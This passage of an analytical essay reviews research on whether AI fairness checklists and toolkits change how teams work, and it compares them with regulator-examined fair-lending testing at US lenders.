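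These figures count papers, not companies. A problem that appears in 120 papers is clearly widespread, but the count doesn't show what share of teams has it or whether that share has fallen.

### What the methods can show

Most of this research relies on interviews, which limits what it can show about a checklist's effects. Some papers used more than one method.

| Method | Papers | What it can show about a checklist |
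|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | How people describe using it, and why they skip items |
| Surveys | 28 | How common an opinion or reported practice is among those who answer |
| Workshops | 26 | How people react to it or would redesign it |
| Contextual inquiry | 3 | What people do with it at work while a researcher watches and asks questions |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Whether it causes a change in what people do |

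Suppose a product manager tells an interviewer that a checklist made the team think about people with accent B. The manager may be right, but the interviewer cannot tell from this whether the team would have thought of the accent anyway. To find out, researchers need to compare the team with similar teams that had no checklist. They also need to test the product to see whether the feature now fails those speakers less often. The manager's account may still be very useful for understanding why the team skipped other items.

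The count of two experiments leaves out some kinds of research, because Deng and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies in which people from industry took part, for example through interviews or surveys. They would have excluded an analysis that measured a company's products before and after it introduced a checklist if no staff were participants. Most of the papers concern older, predictive AI, and Deng and colleagues consider it unclear how far the findings apply to companies that develop generative AI, where models change faster and more organisations are involved.

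### Good templates that staff ignored

Studies of fairness work tend to attract people who already care about it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how other people behave. The researchers worked with a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI practices for all its staff. Between April and November 2023, they spent about 22 hours observing three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four sessions in which a governance team member worked with a data scientist. They also interviewed five people and talked informally with two developers.

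The organisation had done much of what earlier studies recommend. Its templates came with instructions and broke the work into steps, and the governance team trained and coached staff and followed their progress. These measures made very little difference. One data scientist filling in a system design template completed only the section on data sources, which helped with her immediate task, and skipped those on fairness and validation. In project meetings with the governance team, responsible AI came up once, in passing. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, a data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

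One team did complete its assessment templates, but only afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. Anyone who saw those forms could easily assume the team had considered fairness while it could still change the product.

Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Staff had heard so much about bias by race and gender that they dismissed the whole subject if their project involved neither, and so overlooked privacy, safety and effects on other groups. This explanation is a guess, and the observations come from one organisation, where the researchers could take notes but not make recordings. The observations still count against the popular view that checklists fail because staff lack clear instructions or help. These staff had both, but didn't see what the forms had to do with their work.

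### An experiment with more vivid stories

Nahar and colleagues then tested a way to get the attention of people like these. They advertised a study about evaluating machine learning models in general and used a questionnaire to screen out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. Of the 29 participants with usable results, only five were advocates for responsible AI.

Each participant chose a project of their own and did two exercises based on Microsoft's impact assessment template. One exercise was about the unfair allocation of opportunities, and the other was about outputs that stereotype, demean or erase people. In both, participants listed possible harms and ways to reduce them. They did the first exercise without help. For the second, they read at least two short stories, written by a language model, about harm their system might cause.

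Some participants got ordinary stories, which the model wrote from a single prompt. Others got "sticky stories", which went through several more steps to make them concrete, surprising and severe. In one example, maintenance software learns that few people ride a certain lift and keeps delaying its repairs. The only person who uses it is a disabled employee, and the lift eventually traps him for hours during a shareholder meeting.

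| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first exercise, without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Time on the second exercise, with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms listed in the first exercise | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in the second exercise | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New kinds of harm in the second exercise | 0.3 | 1.4 |

People with vivid stories spent twice as long on the second exercise as people with ordinary ones, and found about four and a half times as many new kinds of harm. Both differences remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for participants' experience and previous interest in the subject. The paper's introduction gives the difference in time as tenfold, but the detailed results don't support that.

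Even the smaller figures should be read with some care. The people who later got vivid stories were already quicker at the first exercise, before anyone had read a story, which makes their increase from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes look larger than it otherwise would. The time also includes reading, and participants could ask for up to three extra stories. One person spent 31 minutes on five stories. Finding four and a half times as many new kinds of harm amounts to about one more per person.

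One participant who was given ordinary stories decided the third was the most relevant and asked, "So can I just copy and paste it". Another had ruled out stereotyping as irrelevant to their system, until a vivid story reminded them of their wife's home country. Both could have handed in a completed form. If a checklist item requires only a filled-in fairness section, a team can pass it by copying and pasting.

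In a separate check, a language model rated fewer of the vivid stories as relevant to the product (89%, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones), and one participant called a story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible". A team that spends time on unlikely disasters has less time for existing problems, such as an accent its software misunderstands. Companies could use such stories to start a discussion, but someone who knows the product should decide which ones to work on.

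Finding more harms also doesn't guarantee that teams will fix them. Two months later, Nahar and colleagues emailed 25 of the participants, and nine replied. All six who had read vivid stories reported some change, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. The three who had read ordinary stories reported no specific changes. But people who had made a change were probably more likely to reply, and nobody examined their products.

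### Fairness toolkits

Many checklist items are vague, which might explain why people treat them carelessly. Fairness toolkits, by contrast, turn some of the same concerns into exact calculations. These software packages compute fairness measures and can adjust a model to improve them. Two of the best known are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners try both toolkits for the first time. All of them had dealt with fairness problems at work. Their task was to build a model that predicted which pupils in Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring, then use a toolkit to assess the model and make it fairer.

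Nine participants identified sex as a sensitive characteristic, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such information. This may not help and can even make the results more unequal. None of the seven considered that other details about a pupil might reveal the same information.

The toolkits also changed the problem people tried to solve. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories, such as pass and fail, when they noticed that the toolkits supported this better. The change could matter a lot to pupils near the cutoff, since a pupil just below it might get a tutor while one just above it gets nothing. Most participants copied the toolkits' example code, and only one tried to reason about what a particular fairness measure would mean in this case.

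The session with the toolkits lasted only an hour, which may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would work the same way in their jobs. In an accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with one.

In *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners as they worked through the design of a medical prediction model. The ten who had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness first considered how to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They then had a tutorial on one of two toolkits and did a similar task about the use of medical services.

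In the first task, the newcomers did not readily think about fairness. In the second, they discussed how their model might be unfair and what they could do about it. This improvement is weak evidence that the toolkits themselves helped, because the tutorial had just told participants that the subject was fairness, and no group did the second task without the tutorial.

Many participants also trusted the toolkits too much. Six of the ten newcomers took the results at face value, as did four of the nine people with more experience and two of the 11 with the most. They ran every measure without considering what each one meant, and accepted a model once some measures, often chosen arbitrarily, reached a certain value. One participant said, "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox." AI Fairness 360 has about 70 measures, so a team that runs them all can probably find a few that look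 good.

How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter at least as much as how long they had worked on it. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the case. Half of those who had learned mainly from the code looked at every measure without asking what it meant. One newcomer felt the conversation with the interviewer had changed their thinking more than the toolkit had. The numbers are small, but the findings support giving teams an adviser or approver who asks awkward questions.

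Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that toolkits changed how people thought about other harms, for better or worse. For example, a toolkit doesn't include the question of whether an insurer should predict people's medical needs at all. A checklist can include it, so a company that replaces its checklist with a toolkit gets more exact answers but considers fewer questions.

Companies also need to check that a toolkit still works before they name it in a checklist item. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) found that developers were actively maintaining only 20 of 62 open-source fairness projects.

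### Whether products become fairer

No published study appears to have followed a team through months or years of using a fairness checklist, or to have measured whether a checklist made a product fairer. Evidence on responsible AI tools in general is similarly limited. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 such tools. Most evaluations examined usability, typically with a few participants in an artificial setting. Few considered whether the tool changed how people develop AI, which is usually its purpose. Madaio also led the work on Microsoft's checklist, which has no published evidence of effectiveness either.

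Companies may have better evidence that they have not published. Berman and colleagues considered only public documents, because other organisations can use these when deciding which tools to adopt. They suggest learning from education, where the US government runs a clearinghouse that assesses the research on teaching methods. They also acknowledge that effects on fairness are harder to measure than most, partly because people disagree about what fairness is.

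The closest thing to a test of product outcomes is an experiment that did not involve a checklist. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2020) had about 400 AI engineers each develop an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. They randomly varied the engineers' training data and incentives, and whether the engineers got reminders or technical advice about bias. They then compared 8.2 million of the algorithms' predictions with the actual performance of 20,000 people.

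Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers who had better data also put in more effort and responded more to incentives, which accounted for a third of the data's benefit. Algorithms written by women and by engineers from minorities were no less biased than the others. These findings suggest that checklist items about training data deserve particular attention, provided they require the team to improve the data and not only document it.

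The same approach could work for checklists. A company with 40 products could introduce its checklist for 20 of them, chosen at random, and have someone outside the teams measure the gaps between groups in all 40 at the start and a year later. The results would be rough, because products differ and staff talk to one another, but they would be much better evidence of the checklist's effects than another set of interviews.

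### Should checklists be compulsory?

Without such evidence, there are two competing explanations for why checklists often seem to change little. One is that busy teams skip them because they are optional and vague, which would mean companies should make them compulsory and precise. The other is that compulsory checklists mostly produce paperwork.

Some of the evidence for making checklists mandatory comes from the people who would have to use them. One developer in the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. Practitioners who helped design the Microsoft checklist expected busy teams to drop unofficial work first.

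Stronger evidence comes from US banks and other lenders. Federal law has banned discrimination in credit for about 50 years, and lenders have used algorithms for most of that time. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders comply. Every interviewee who worked for a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated fair-lending team. Nearly all of them believed they had to test their models for discrimination, and they had procedures for it.

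The details vary from lender to lender, but the work often follows the same steps:

1. **Rate the risk.** Staff consider what a model does and how directly it affects customers. The riskiest models get the most thorough tests.
2. **Review the inputs.** They look for protected characteristics, such as race, and for information that could stand in for them. Many lenders keep a green list of acceptable inputs, a yellow list of those that need more analysis and a red list of those that nobody may use.
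3. **Test the results.** For models that approve or price loans, they check whether the outcomes put a protected group at a disadvantage, even if the model never uses that group's characteristic.

The first step is a sensible way to limit paperwork, because teams answer the hardest questions only for the models that can do the most damage.

Black and colleagues found that examinations by regulators had done the most to drive this work. Examiners can inspect a lender routinely, without a complaint or suspicion. They can tell the lender to correct weaknesses, and can begin formal proceedings if it doesn't. The federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints from workers.

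Black and colleagues interviewed people about procedures and did not measure lending decisions, so none of this proves that loans are fairer. Lenders also differed widely in how they tested for discrimination and how hard they looked for a less discriminatory model, and business incentives often limited what the teams could achieve.

There is also evidence against compulsion. In their review, Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees, forms and reviews to satisfy a rule but goes on working as before. They cite Edelman's research on personnel departments, which grew in response to US anti-discrimination law without necessarily changing how employers treated people. They also cite Waldman's similar findings on privacy. A few studies in their review looked at regulated fields, including finance, recruitment and healthcare, where organisations often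 formally required fairness tests but rarely provided the support or experts to carry them out.

This seems to contradict the findings on lenders. The difference may be that many of those organisations had rules but nobody regularly inspected the work, although no study has tested this. New York City's hiring law fits this explanation, because it required audits but state auditors found the city's enforcement ineffective.

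| Setting | Was the work compulsory? | Who examined it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation observed by Nahar and colleagues | Mostly not, though managers sometimes asked for it | A governance team that mainly coached and encouraged | Staff skipped sections, did the minimum or filled in forms afterwards |
| Employers in New York City | Yes, for certain hiring tools | The city, which missed many potential violations | Students found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers |
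| US lenders | Yes | Government examiners, routinely | Dedicated teams and regular tests, with varying methods |

These three cases differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits what happened with surgical checklists, where nurses recorded final checks that never took place and nobody could tell from the records alone. Whether people do compulsory work properly seems to depend on whether someone competent reviews the results and can act on them.

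A compulsory form can also prompt serious thought if its content is good enough. Seven people in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues worked for organisations with established responsible AI procedures, such as mandatory assessments, and followed them mainly because they had to. The three who read ordinary stories listed obvious harms and routine remedies, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" The four who read vivid stories thought more about the risks and their own part in reducing them, and one said, "I wasn't expecting it to go this deep". Seven people are far too few to settle the argument, but their responses suggest that resentment of a compulsory process doesn't have to last the whole exercise.

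The fairness programmes at US lenders may soon provide a better test. After Black and colleagues finished their interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the regulators, changed its rule on credit discrimination. The rule no longer makes lenders liable for practices that discriminate in effect but not in intent, although courts have consistently found that the law itself prohibits such practices. If lenders keep testing their models as thoroughly as before, habit and the fear of lawsuits may be enough to sustain the work. If they cut back, other companies should be wary of relying on a compulsory checklist that nobody inspects.
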